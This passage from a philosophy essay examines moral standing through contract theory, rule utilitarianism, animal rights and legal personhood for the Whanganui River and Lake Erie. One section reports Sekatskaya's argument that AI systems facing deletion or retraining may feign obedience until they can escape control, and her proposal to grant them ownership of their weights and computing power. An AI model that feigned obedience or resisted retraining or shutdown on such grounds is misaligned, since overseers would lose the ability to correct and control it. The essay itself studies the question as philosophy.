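The argument therefore works only for people who are good at spotting cheats and who live among enough others willing to cooperate. Gauthier thought that many people were in this position. The argument also compares only two dispositions, and someone might do better still with a third, which looks like constraint until the other party has acted.

### From a rational disposition to a rational act

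Suppose the first town has become a constrained maximiser, and the second has recognised this and built its treatment plant. The first town would get 1 instead of 2/3 if it polluted now. Gauthier holds that it is still rational for the town to treat its sewage, because the town would be acting on a disposition it was rational to acquire.

Derek Parfit's cases of "rational irrationality" in *Reasons and Persons* cast doubt on this step. In one, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. In a case closer to Gauthier's, a man on a desert island has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, which lets him force the only other inhabitant to work for him. The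 other inhabitant escapes by visibly turning himself into someone who always ignores threats. One day the man with the bomb forgets this and demands a coconut under threat. The other refuses, knowing that the bomb will kill them both, and it does. He had good reason to acquire his disposition, but Parfit denies that it was rational to act on it in this case.

Gauthier argued in 1984 that it could be rational to carry out even a nuclear threat that had failed to deter. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he gave this up and adopted a narrower test: an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than she would have been if she had never adopted it. The man who refuses to hand over the coconut fails this test, since he would have lived if he had never adopted his plan. The town passes, since it gets 2/3 by keeping faith and would have got 1/3 as a known exploiter. This deals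 with Parfit's island. But the town can still get 1 by breaking faith, and it is not clear why it should compare its 2/3 with the 1/3 it would have got instead of the 1 it could get now.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, turns this into an objection about timing. Before the second town has acted, the first town's disposition is useful because it brings about the second town's cooperation. Afterwards it only keeps the first town from taking the larger payoff. So if it is rational to act on whichever disposition it is advantageous to have, the first town should now change its disposition and pollute. Gauthier might answer that the second town would have foreseen this, so the first needed a disposition it could not drop. MacIntosh replies that such a disposition would force the town to cooperate without making it rational to do so. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) says that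 to adopt such a disposition is to have "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

MacIntosh proposes that the agent change what she wants. If she would do better by preferring to cooperate with people who share that preference, she has reason to acquire it, and once she has it, she cooperates because that is what she most wants to do. He thinks it is rational to keep a set of preferences unless having a different set would serve the current ones better. Once the other party has acted, returning to her old preferences would serve those but frustrate her new ones, so she has no reason to return. She is in much the same position as Schmidtz's Kate, who no longer needs her teenage reason for choosing surgery. As with the toxin, though, seeing that the preference would benefit her may not be enough for her to acquire it.

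MacIntosh sees a problem with this solution, since someone who does what she most prefers is not under any constraint. If the disposition is a mechanism, it constrains her but her cooperation is not voluntary, whereas if it is a preference, her cooperation is voluntary but unconstrained. Both possibilities make it hard to explain her partner's standing. In the first, he is safe from her as a passer-by is safe from a chained dog. In the second, he is safe because she likes cooperating with people of his sort. But if she owes him something, he should have a claim on her whether or not she likes it, and Gauthier had hoped to explain that claim.

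### Agreements that nobody made

Gauthier asks what people would have agreed to if they had bargained with one another about how to behave, each knowing his or her own talents and possessions. He thinks rational bargainers would choose the terms that make the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each person's concession as a proportion of the most he or she could have hoped to gain. He also requires each person to leave out of the bargain anything gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. He adapts this requirement, which he calls the proviso, from John Locke.

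But people would have agreed to almost anything in some situation. A townsman would have agreed to hop to work every Monday if somebody had offered him enough money, but nobody did, so he has no reason to hop. Gauthier therefore needs to explain why his imagined bargain binds people who were never in it and who want only to advance their own ends. In *Twenty-Five On* (2013) he answered that a society whose members keep to the terms they would have agreed to comes as close as possible to being a voluntary association. Many people would like to live in such a society. But this answer gives no reason to a person who doesn't care whether his society is like a voluntary association, and Gauthier had set out to give everybody a reason.

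### A mistake about one's own interests

Suppose a man who cares only about himself uses his motorboat to swamp a stranger's canoe for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's theory, he has broken a rule that would have been worth accepting. A general ban on such behaviour benefits him more than the fun does, and others would exclude him from those benefits if they could tell he would ignore the ban. His mistake is therefore similar to misjudging his own interests, though more complicated. The stranger's terror matters to this explanation only because it would have led her to insist on the ban.

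This seems to be the wrong kind of reason. If the man later felt guilty, he would feel guilty about what he did to her, and his neighbours would blame him in a way that they would never blame someone for choosing a bad policy. Nicholas Southwood discusses this problem in *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality* (2010), and Prichard would have recognised it. On Gauthier's theory, the stranger's mattering consists entirely in the protection of beneficial rules, and critics object that this leaves her out of the explanation. The problem differs from that of the demon who wants admiration, since Gauthier is not arguing that the stranger must matter because it would be useful to think so. Critics also expect a man with only these reasons to be a grudging neighbour, who does as little as he can and is glad when others become worse at detecting cheats, provided that they still cooperate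 with him.

There are good replies to the objection, and they have led at least some people who once thought it decisive to soften it. If all reasons depend on what a person wants, the critic can tell the man in the motorboat that he ought to have cared about the stranger's terror, but has nothing to add if he says he doesn't care. Gauthier can agree that people who do care about her should leave her alone for her own sake. His argument is for people who don't, and on this view of reasons, an argument meant to persuade a man with no concern for anyone must appeal to something else he wants. Someone who dislikes this result should perhaps attack the Humean theory of reasons rather than Gauthier's use of it. Besides, much of ordinary morality does feel like a burden that people would prefer not to bear.

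Gauthier also denies that his cooperators will remain indifferent to one another. In a chapter on what he calls the liberal individual, he suggests that people who gain from working together come to care about their partners and to enjoy the activity itself, as members of an orchestra do. The tennis player changes in the same way, but comes to care about a game rather than a partner. This plausibly describes many people, but it depends on their psychology. The man in the motorboat may never come to care, and under the theory his treatment of the stranger would then still be a mistake about his own interests.

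### Whether animals can be parties

Gauthier accepted that his theory covers fewer beings than ordinary morality does. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Some other contract theorists have tried several ways of including animals.

In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers works with the contract theories of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who build some impartiality into the agreement. Rawls imagines people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own talents, wealth or place in society. Carruthers concludes that only rational agents will get rights directly, because rational agents choose the rules out of self-interest. He assumes for the sake of argument that no animals are rational agents.

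One might appoint some of the people behind the veil to speak for animals, much as Stone wanted guardians to speak for lakes. Carruthers objects that these representatives would have no reason to accept anything less than equal rights for animals, and that there would be no good reason to refuse representatives to plants, mountains or ancient buildings. His main objection is that the arrangement is arbitrary, because morality would become whatever rules people would agree on if they already believed that animals had standing. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, had suggested instead that the people behind the veil should not know their species. Carruthers replies that this would undermine the theory's claim that human beings construct morality so that they can live together.

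On Scanlon's theory, a rule is acceptable if nobody who wants to reach a free agreement could reasonably reject it. Real people take part in this agreement, and many of them love animals. Carruthers denies that animal lovers can veto rules that ignore animals' interests. If they could, other people could veto rules that let their neighbours dress, make love or worship as they please. He allows that animal lovers can ask others not to distress them, just as lovers of architecture can ask the owner of a fine old house not to deface it. But this protects animals mainly in public.

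Carruthers tests this with Astrid, an astronaut who has left the solar system for good with her cat and the *Mona Lisa*. Out of boredom, she uses the painting as a dartboard. Carruthers might regret this, but he thinks she does nothing wrong, because nobody will ever see the painting again. Then she uses the cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever know about this either, yet it seems clearly wrong because of what she does to the cat. Later in the book, Carruthers argues that the act is wrong because it reveals her cruel character. That may be enough to condemn Astrid, but it does not mean that she wrongs the cat.

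Babies and very senile people are not rational agents either, so Carruthers has to explain why they have moral standing if animals do not. His first argument is a slippery slope. There is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between a dull adult and a severely disabled one, and most people are not careful theorists. If they got used to denying rights to some human beings, unscrupulous people would find it easier to deny them to others. Excluding animals carries no such danger, because there is a sharp line between them and humans. His second argument is that rules denying children rights would be unstable. A man who faces five days trapped in a mine because somebody's Mercedes is blocking the way out may destroy the car, however much its owner loves it. Nobody could accept the destruction of a child on the same terms. Parents could not live with rules that protected their children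 only as cherished property, so the rules must give children rights of their own.

These arguments come closer than any so far to deriving standing from benefits. The reason for including babies is that rational adults would otherwise be in danger or in conflict with one another. Yet Carruthers insists that babies really have rights as a result. Regan had used a similar argument to show that people should treat babies as if they had rights, and Carruthers thinks a contract theorist can drop the "as if". He can claim this if having rights consists in being covered by the rules that rational agents would choose.

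It is less clear that these rights pass the usefulness test. Many societies have practised infanticide without sliding into wider killing. Carruthers's first reply is that custom and religion kept those societies stable, and that modern people can't rely on such support because they have to defend their rules in open discussion. This seems to concede that a baby's claim to life depends on how well adults can keep to a distinction. If psychologists found a way to teach everyone to draw the line safely, the first argument would no longer apply, and the case for the baby's rights would rest entirely on parents' love. Few people think that a baby's rights depend on such discoveries.

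### Standing in degrees

Andrew I. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, thinks that a contract closer to Gauthier's can give some animals standing. He borrows a distinction from the contract theorist Christopher Morris. Those who can restrain themselves in return for others' restraint may have primary standing. The parties can also agree to owe something to a being that cannot do this, which gives it secondary standing. Cohen applies the same idea to infants.

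If an animal has secondary standing, people owe duties to the animal itself, which is more than the protection a thing gets as somebody's property or medicine. Cohen illustrates the weaker protection with the Gila monster, a lizard whose saliva contains compounds that help to treat diabetes. People might well forbid the pointless destruction of Gila monsters, but someone who broke the rule might wrong only other people. Suppose instead that a third of the townspeople love the lake's herons and will not join any agreement that lets people shoot them. The others want their cooperation, so they accept a rule that everyone owes it to the herons to leave them alone. The rule then binds a man who meets a heron on a deserted shore as much as it would in front of a crowd, and if he shoots the heron, he wrongs it. In this respect the heron is better off than Astrid's cat.

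On Cohen's account, standing also varies in how many people owe an animal something, how many of its interests they must consider, and how heavily those interests weigh. He expects the parties to favour human beings and to discount the welfare of some or all animals. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) argues that the approach is more inclusive than its critics, and Gauthier himself, have supposed, and that it can justify equal standing in some respects for human persons and enough standing for many animals to require "decent treatment".

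The herons' standing still depends on the people who spoke up for them. Cohen recognises that an agreement can change when the parties or their circumstances do, and that the animals' advocates may have too little bargaining power to give the others a reason to agree. If the heron lovers move away, the remaining townspeople may agree on new rules under which nobody owes the herons anything. Until they do, the herons have a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's enjoyment of them, much like the legal standing of a lake whose fish have died.

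A 2014 contractarian argument for animal rights treats some animals as parties to the agreement in their own right. An animal qualifies for rights if it changes its behaviour in response to how people treat it, and if people lose more from its response to bad treatment than they gain by treating it badly. The animal need not be dangerous, since a dog that sulks and avoids an unkind owner deprives him of its affection. Mosquitoes don't qualify, because they bite people regardless of how people treat them. Bees might once have had a right to their honey, because they stung anyone who took it, but they would have lost it when people invented protective clothing.

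On this argument, animals that fail these conditions may still have "protectorate status". People who do have rights may care enough about a species to make others leave it alone, and young children are similarly protected by their parents' readiness to retaliate. The duties are owed to the protectors, so the status would end if the last protector died. Little of this is standing in the ordinary sense, as the bees and the children show. Beekeeping suits protect people from stings but changed nothing about bees, and an orphan whom nobody would avenge has the same interests as a child with fierce parents.

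### Those left outside and those who walk away

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among human beings but were too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat them gently, but people would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. Someone who bases all of morality on mutual advantage cannot appeal to humanity as Hume did, because an agent without humane feelings would have no reason to be gentle.

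Being trusting or peaceable, like being weak, can leave someone outside the agreement. In Gauthier's calculation, a cooperator is protected by her ability to recognise cheats, so someone who is easy to fool gets less protection, and gets least from the people who are best at fooling her. MacIntosh describes the constrained maximiser as cooperating only where she would otherwise lose the other party's cooperation. She would therefore have no reason to hold back from exploiting a community of pacifists who would go on cooperating whatever anyone did to them. Yet most people would say that those who are trusting or peaceable have at least as strong a claim to fair treatment as those who are suspicious and ready to retaliate.

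Standing that rests on agreement can also end. Suppose the lake town gains 4 units a year by trading with a fishing hamlet. If it seized the fishing grounds instead, the hamlet would fight back and the town would gain only 3. The town therefore does well to be a constrained maximiser, keeping its bargain even when it could cheat the fishermen over a shipment undetected. Then the town buys an armed patrol boat, and seizing the grounds would bring in 6, more than it gains from trade.

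A constrained maximiser passes up the gains from cheating only when an arrangement leaves her better off than she would be with none, and this arrangement no longer does. Gauthier's condition likewise assumes that u'' is greater than u'. If mutual defection came to be worth 0.6 to one party while cooperation was still worth 2/3, and half the population were constrained maximisers, p would have to exceed 15q. If mutual defection came to be worth more than cooperation, even perfect skill at recognising partners would not make constraint rational. So the agreement protects the hamlet from the town's temptation to cheat, but not from the patrol boat. The fishermen have lost their standing, although nothing about them that bears on what anyone owes them has changed.

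Gauthier's proviso, which forbids people to better themselves by making others worse off, does not obviously help the hamlet. On his theory, people have reason to respect the proviso because they want to cooperate with those others, and the town no longer wants to cooperate with the hamlet.

If the town doesn't know who will own the patrol boat in twenty years, it might have reason to accept a bargain that nobody can leave. This argument is sound for parties whose fortunes may really be reversed. It doesn't protect the herons, which will never own a patrol boat, and it gives little protection to a hamlet that everyone knows will stay small. Rawls's veil would protect the hamlet by making everyone choose without knowing which place they live in. But a town that already knows it is the strong one will ask why it should be bound by what it would have chosen in ignorance. The answer is that this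 would be fair, but that introduces a moral limit at the start of the argument, as Piper said such arguments must.

Scanlon avoids the problem differently, by treating the contract as an account of only one part of morality. He allows that people may have other reasons not to torture an animal. A contract theorist who follows him can say the same about Hume's creatures. Gauthier can't, because he wanted to derive all of morality from the pursuit of one's own ends.

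### Two proposals about AI systems

Humans have usually been the stronger party in these examples, but Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, considers a contract in which they might be the weaker one. She argues that advanced AI systems will be agents with their own goals, and that threatening to delete or retrain them gives them a reason to feign obedience until they can escape control. She proposes replacing control with a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would treat deleting a digital agent as a crime and give such agents ownership of their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and of the computing power they need.

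Sekatskaya asks why a superintelligent system would stay loyal after receiving these rights. She answers that it might have made humane values part of its identity, and that if it had not, other AI systems would have an interest in stopping it from seizing power. Such systems would also depend on human society for electricity, chips and working institutions, all of which a war would put at risk. She doesn't claim that these reasons guarantee loyalty. All but the first rely on advantage and are open to the objection about the patrol boat. If robots could one day run the power stations, AI systems would have less to lose by leaving the contract. She replies that even then a conflict would endanger the system that began it, but this is true only while humans or rival systems can still seriously harm it.

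The case for these rights rests largely on stability, and that part of it doesn't support rights for a group that couldn't threaten anyone. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from an AI system's capacities rather than the threat it could pose. They use Rawls's later, political conception of a person, on which someone counts as a full and equal member of society if she has two "moral powers". The first is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved by them, and the second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person and a source of valid claims.

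Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that present systems have these powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless people deliberately design them to. If such systems did exist, they tentatively favour accepting them as persons while rethinking what persons owe one another. Artificial persons would differ from human ones in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate, so giving both identical rights might make little sense.

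Cooperation matters in this account too, but what counts is a person's ability to cooperate on fair terms, whether or not anyone benefits. An artificial person that became obsolete would keep its claims, just as the clerk keeps hers when a machine outperforms her. The account passes the usefulness test because it doesn't make standing depend on benefits. DeGrazia would still reject it, because he thinks we can act for a being's own sake only if it has feelings.

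## Standing conferred by rules that are justified by their effects

In Gauthier's theory, the fishing hamlet lost its standing when the town bought a patrol boat, because the town no longer gained from dealing fairly with the hamlet. Standing conferred by a rule can be less sensitive to such changes, because people may adopt a rule for its effects and then apply it without asking about the effects of each act. Rawls (1955) used this idea in *Two Concepts of Rules* to defend utilitarianism, which judges acts or institutions by how much good they do for everyone. If the idea also works for moral standing, people could grant a lake standing because doing so is beneficial, and then owe it to the lake to keep it clean even in years when keeping it clean isn't beneficial.

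### Judges, legislators and promises

Rawls imagines a son who asks his father why a man called J is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put one another in jail, the father says it is to protect good people from bad ones. The judge sentences J because of what he did, while legislators decide whether to have prisons by considering their future effects.

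Critics had argued that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if this would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls replies that the critics need to say who would have the authority to do this, and under what rules. He imagines an institution, "telishment", that lets senior officials arrange to convict an innocent man during a crime wave. Citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty, and each would fear being next. A utilitarian legislator would therefore almost certainly reject telishment. Without the power it gives officials, judges can ask only whether the accused is guilty.

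Promising works in a similar way. If a man says he broke his promise because breaking it was best on the whole, Rawls thinks we should wonder whether he knows what a promise is. People make promises so that others can plan around them, which would be impossible if people could reconsider each promise on its merits. The practice allows some excuses, perhaps including extremely severe consequences of keeping the promise, but not a small gain in overall benefit.

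Suppose the lake town makes a rule that the lake has a claim to clean water, which only an emergency such as a drought can override, and appoints a guardian to enforce it. The council can justify the rule by citing fish, drinking water and gentler neighbours. But if the mill's manager asks why he isn't allowed to discharge waste tonight, the guardian answers that the lake has a claim against it. She doesn't mention the fish, just as the judge doesn't mention deterrence when he explains why J is guilty. Claim 2 of the original puzzle says that standing granted for its benefits depends on usefulness. That would then be true of the town's reason for having the rule, but false of the guardian's reason for enforcing it.

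The case of telishment also shows a difference between lakes and people. Much of the harm in telishment comes from citizens' fear that officials will make an exception of them. People who know that others will respect their rights, even when that means giving up some benefit, can plan their lives without that fear, and this is a strong reason to make their rights firm. Lakes and herons can't worry about what the council will decide next year, so the argument for a firm rule about the lake has to rely on other effects.

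### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that utilitarians should judge each act by its own effects. In "Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism" (1956), he asked why anyone who accepts a rule for its benefits should follow it when he knows that breaking it would do more good. He called this rule worship. In his example, a man on a desert island promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he gives it to a hospital, which can do more good with it. Smart thought the man does right, because nobody else knows about the promise and so breaking it doesn't weaken anyone's trust in promises.

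Rawls had already discussed a similar case, in which a son makes his dying father a promise about the estate that nobody else hears. Rawls suggests that the son consider whether the practice of promising should excuse people who break such promises for the general good. The son would see that it should not, because if it did, nobody could ask for a deathbed promise or give one. This is a good reason to leave the excuse out of the rule that people teach one another. Smart could agree and still say that the son, who alone knows of the promise, should quietly give the money to the hospital.

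Rawls also replies that some acts are possible only under a rule. Nobody can strike out without the game of baseball, though anyone can swing a piece of wood. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood what he is doing. Rawls contrasts rules like these with rules of thumb, such as not telling fatally ill patients what is wrong with them. A doctor can tell a patient the truth whether or not the rule exists, and she may set it aside when following it would be a mistake.

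The lake's rule has features of both. People can pour waste into the lake without any rule, but doing so infringes the lake's rights only if some rule gives it rights. Even the rules of baseball don't settle whether a player should stay on the field when a spectator collapses. The mill's manager can likewise admit that he would be infringing the lake's rights and ask why he should care, so the town still needs a reason to treat its rule as binding.

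If the rule made an exception for every case in which fouling the lake would do more good, people who followed it would do exactly what Smart recommends, and the rule would add nothing. Defenders of firm rules usually appeal to the risk of error, the value of trust and the drawbacks of reopening a settled question.

### When the mill offers more than the lake is worth

Suppose the lake is worth 15 a year in nine years out of ten and 11 in the tenth, and that any pollution clears within a year. The mill offers 12 every year. A town that follows the rule gets 146 over the decade, while a town that judges every year correctly sells once and gets 147. But officials make mistakes. Selling in a good year costs the town 3, and refusing in the bad year costs it 1. If officials misjudge one year in five, the town can expect only 141.4. The rule does better unless officials misjudge fewer than about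 one year in 28.

This is a strong argument for the rule, and officials under pressure from the mill may well be wrong more often than that. John Austin, a nineteenth-century legal philosopher whom Rawls quotes, made a similar point about calculations made on the spur of the moment. But Austin also thought it absurd to treat such a rule as inflexible in rare cases. Suppose the fishing declines for good, the lake is worth 11 every year, and everyone agrees on the figure. The rule now leaves the town worse off by 1 every year and no longer protects it from any mistake.

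Trust might supply the missing reason to keep the rule. Suppose a hotelier built on the shore because the town's rule looked firm, and his business brings the town 2 a year. He would leave if the council began selling exceptions. Keeping the rule is then worth 13 a year, so the town should refuse the mill's 12. Trust also counts against secret exceptions, because a rule that allowed them would reassure nobody. But trust protects the hotelier's plans rather than the lake, and the council could respect those plans by announcing the repeal ten years ahead or by paying him to move. And if the mill raises its offer to 14, the offer is worth more than keeping the rule, even with the hotelier's business included.

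Reopening the question also has a cost. If an inquiry with experts, hearings and lawyers costs 5, the town shouldn't hold one when it could gain only 1 in a single year. It should refuse even to hear the mill's request, since otherwise the mill would apply every year. But if the lake's value has fallen permanently, the town could gain 1 every year, and the inquiry would pay for itself after five years.

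Smart could accept most of this, because he allowed that people should follow rules of thumb when they have no time to calculate or might be biased. The replies explain why the guardian should enforce the rule while it is in force, and why the council should leave it alone after one bad year, but they don't give the town a reason to keep the rule once it clearly and permanently does more harm than good. Rawls's own account allows for this, since he says that a person who questions the rules of a practice takes up the "office of a reformer", and reformers may appeal to effects. The lake's standing would therefore pass the usefulness test when the guardian applies it but fail when a reformer does. The council could put the rule in a constitution that is very hard to amend, but if its reasons for doing so are benefits, those reasons can lapse too.

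### Companies

Standing can be real even if it depends on a rule. A promise creates a real obligation, although promises depend on a human practice. Tribe expected people to regard a forest's rights at first as a legal fiction, like the separate existence of a company, but the rule that treats companies as separate has large practical effects.

Aron Salomon sold his boot business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. In 1896 the House of Lords refused, because in law the company was a different person from Salomon. The usual reason for letting people form such companies is that they invest more readily if they can't lose everything they own, but the judges didn't ask whether protecting Salomon would encourage anyone to invest.

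A company's claims are independent of its usefulness in the same way. A customer who owes it money can't refuse to pay because it no longer does any good. But its shareholders may wind it up when they no longer want it, and hardly anyone thinks this would violate a right to life. They may owe its staff and creditors something, but they owe the company itself nothing. The rules give a company claims against others, but no claim to go on existing or to have the rules kept in place.

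Most people think human beings also have a claim on what the rules are. In Stone's first slave society, only the master could sue over a beating. This left the slave without a remedy, and it also wronged him, because he had a claim to better rules. So even if the lake's standing under the town's rule is as real as a company's, it is much less than what people usually mean by moral standing.

### The Whanganui River

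New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made a river on the North Island a legal person, and people there often compare its status to a company's. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* likens the river to a registered company, whose legal identity is separate from its shareholders'. But it adds that the purpose of the river's legal personality is to let iwi (Māori tribes) protect their ancestors, which is not why companies have legal personality.

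Parliament passed the Act partly to settle historical claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, and not only because it expected the river's legal personality to be useful. The introduction to New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* explains that these claims largely concern how the Crown took control of the river, for instance by removing minerals and traditional structures and by diverting the headwaters for hydroelectric power. Repairing this wrong to people is a different kind of reason from providing a benefit such as clean drinking water, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone can wrong the river.

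The Act also recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as "an indivisible and living whole", including its metaphysical elements, and in a separate section declares it a legal person. The declaration creates a new legal status, but the recognition treats the living whole as something that already existed. People who share the view of the river recorded in the Act can therefore say that Parliament created only the river's legal personality and acknowledged what was already there.

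The Act also lists four "intrinsic values" of the river. One is that the river sustains the health and well-being of the communities along it, which a philosopher would ordinarily call a benefit to people. Another is the saying "I am the River and the River is me", which the Act explains as an inalienable connection between the river and its iwi and hapū (clans), who have a responsibility to it. The original puzzle depends on separating benefits to the river from benefits to everyone else. If the iwi are in some sense the river, that separation is less clear, and an argument from their well-being may not be an argument from the well-being of anyone other than the river. A statute cannot establish that this view of the river is correct, but it does show that some people who defend a river by what it gives to people do not think of it as a means.

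One person nominated by the iwi and one nominated on behalf of the Crown act in the river's name and must act in its interests, much as Stone's guardians would. The parts of the riverbed that the Crown had owned now belong to the river, and nobody may sell or mortgage them while they remain part of its bed. Even if the river's representatives consent to a project, the authority deciding on it must still consider its effects on the river.

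Elsewhere the river's rights are weaker. Its representatives may have a say in applications to take its water, dam it or discharge waste into it, but their consent isn't required. Existing permits and private property rights continue. Officials must take the river's status into account and explain in their decisions how they did so, but they keep their discretion. A mill like the one in the lake example might still get its permit. Reynecke, a critic of the Act, calls the framework "instrumentally hollow" and argues that legal personality has sidestepped Māori claims to power, property and sovereignty.

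The Act was still in force in July 2026, when Parliament made a minor amendment to it. An ordinary majority could repeal it, but repeal would break a settlement with the Whanganui iwi and so wrong them. Whether repeal would also wrong the river depends on whether the river had a claim before 2017, as the language of recognition implies it did.

### Lake Erie

Toledo, Ohio, tried to give a lake rights more directly. In August 2014, toxins from algae in Lake Erie left nearly half a million people in and around the city without safe tap water for three days. Residents then campaigned for a Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which voters added to the city's charter in 2019 by 61 per cent to 39, on a turnout of nine per cent. The bill declared that the lake and its watershed have a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", and let any resident sue to enforce that right.

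A farming business that spreads fertiliser in the watershed sued the next day, and both sides agreed to an injunction that blocked enforcement during the case. In February 2020 a federal judge, Jack Zouhary, struck down the whole law (*Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights*, 2020). He found it unconstitutionally vague, because nobody could tell whether acts such as catching fish, pulling up weeds or planting corn infringed the lake's right to flourish. He also held that a city may not override state law to protect a lake that borders four states and two countries. Kilbert (2020) points out in *Lake Erie Bill of Rights* that the judge did not object to the idea that a lake can have enforceable rights. The city dropped its appeal that May, citing its budget.

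The judge's complaint about vagueness matters for the two-level argument because Rawls says that the rules of a practice must be publicly known and that people must be able to learn them and act on them. Toledo's voters had good reasons for wanting a rule, but the law they passed didn't tell a farmer what the lake could claim from him. Zouhary noted that Madison, Wisconsin, had validly restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus, which feeds algae. A rule like that is clear but gives a lake no standing. Kilbert suggests combining a clear rule with standing by letting residents sue in the lake's name to stop farms in the city from operating without an approved plan for managing nutrients.

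In July 2019 Ohio's legislature had already added a section to a 2,600-page budget bill providing that nature and ecosystems have no standing in the state's courts of common pleas, where the charter had said residents should sue. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says it helped to secure the amendment, and it had warned that the charter could affect businesses with permits to discharge waste water. The section, titled *Standing of nature or ecosystem*, was still in the Ohio Revised Code in December 2025. State agencies can still enforce pollution laws, so the lake keeps some protection, but nobody can sue on its behalf.

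The loss of these rights does not prove that they were unreal, because legislatures can take away human beings' legal rights too. In 1935 the Nuremberg Laws deprived German Jews of their citizenship. Nearly everyone would say that this wronged them, since they had a claim to equal treatment that no legislature had given them and none could remove. If Lake Erie has such a claim, Ohio's legislators have wronged it by barring it from the courts. But if its standing came only from the charter, they did not wrong the lake, because no rule entitled it to keep the rights the charter gave it. They may still have failed the people of Toledo.

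Kilbert asks why a real entity like a lake should not benefit from rights if a fictional one like a corporation can. This is a fair question about law. But a car park is as real as a lake, and the comparison with corporations can't show that the lake has any claim beyond those lawmakers choose to give it.

### Callicott on intrinsic value and human rights

The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott thinks that talk of nature's intrinsic value can change policy even if such value is not an objective property. In *The Pragmatic Power and Promise of Theoretical Environmental Ethics* (2002), he responds to pragmatists such as Bryan Norton, who held that people will protect nature equally well whether they value it as a means or as an end. Callicott doubts this because many species are of no use to people, and only a few people are interested in them.

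He argues that intrinsic value works in policy much as human rights do. Suppose a developer wants to build a shopping mall on a wetland. If the wetland has only instrumental value, conservationists must prove that it is worth more than the mall, but if people recognise its intrinsic value, the developer must prove that the mall would do enough good to justify destroying it. This protection is strong but not absolute. Similarly, a city can take a house to make way for a railway line even if the owner would not sell at any price, but it must show a large public benefit and compensate the owner.

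In the lake town, the mill would then have to justify its discharge, and a gain of 2 a year would not be enough. The town would have a rule of the kind Rawls describes, and the guardian could use it without first settling what makes the lake valuable. Callicott thinks activists can do the same, since few human rights campaigners follow philosophers' debates about where rights come from.

His evidence that the idea has practical power mostly shows that the words have spread. He found a Minnesota management plan that attributed "intrinsic value" to Lake Superior's fish, and an American activist told readers that academic philosophy was shaping the conservation movement. Neither example shows that an official decided a case differently. He also thought that the United Nations General Assembly might endorse the Earth Charter, which says that every form of life has value regardless of its worth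 to people, and that this might have effects comparable to those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The charter's supporters hoped the Assembly would endorse it in 2002, but it did not. UNESCO recognised the charter in 2003.

Callicott calls human rights a fiction that Western moral philosophers created. If he is right, nobody can object that the lake's rights are invented while people's are not. But if all rights are invented, it is harder to say what is wrong with abolishing one that has stopped being useful. The preamble to the Universal Declaration refers to recognising rights that people already have, presumably to rule out such an argument.

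Callicott comes close to the problem when he imagines growing too old or ill to be useful to anyone. He says he will still value himself intrinsically and will expect others to do the same, or at least to act as if they did. Acting as if they did may be enough for someone who wants only to be safe. But his confidence that others ought to treat him well seems to come partly from the fact that his life will still matter to him. A heron's life may matter to it in a similar way, but on most views a lake has nothing like this. The same rule could protect all three, but if it were repealed, Callicott would have grounds for complaint that the lake might not have.

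### Goodin on representing nature's interests

In "Enfranchising the Earth, and Its Alternatives" (1996), the political theorist Robert Goodin starts instead from the democratic principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have those interests represented. If natural things have interests of their own, the principle seems to apply to them too. Their claim to representation then comes from their interests, whether or not representing them benefits anyone else.

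Since trees and rivers can't vote, Goodin proposes that people can represent them by taking nature's interests into their own, so that those interests are "encapsulated" in the interests of voters. He hopes enough people will do this to give nature the protection it deserves, and he thinks they are more likely to where citizens have to discuss their choices with one another. Human concern matters on this account because it brings nature's interests into politics, but it doesn't create nature's claim to protection.

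A weakness of this arrangement is that herons cannot say whether the townspeople who vote on their behalf have understood what they need, and cannot replace those voters. In 1820 James Mill argued that women did not need the vote because the interests of almost all of them were included in those of their fathers or husbands, but women, unlike herons, could eventually answer him for themselves.

Goodin's argument assumes that natural things have interests that count, so it also won't persuade someone who denies this. DeGrazia would accept the assumption for the herons and reject it for the lake. For those who accept it, natural things can lose political support without losing standing. If the heron lovers move away, there may be nobody left to vote for the herons, but the remaining townspeople will still be ignoring interests they ought to represent.

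## The argument that usefulness presupposes something that matters in itself

Goodin starts from nature's interests, while some Kantian philosophers start from the interests that people take for granted because they are their own. When Stone's imagined readers asked what was in it for "us", they assumed that a benefit to them would be a reason to act. These philosophers ask what justifies that assumption, and argue that whatever justifies it also gives other beings moral standing.

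### What usefulness is for

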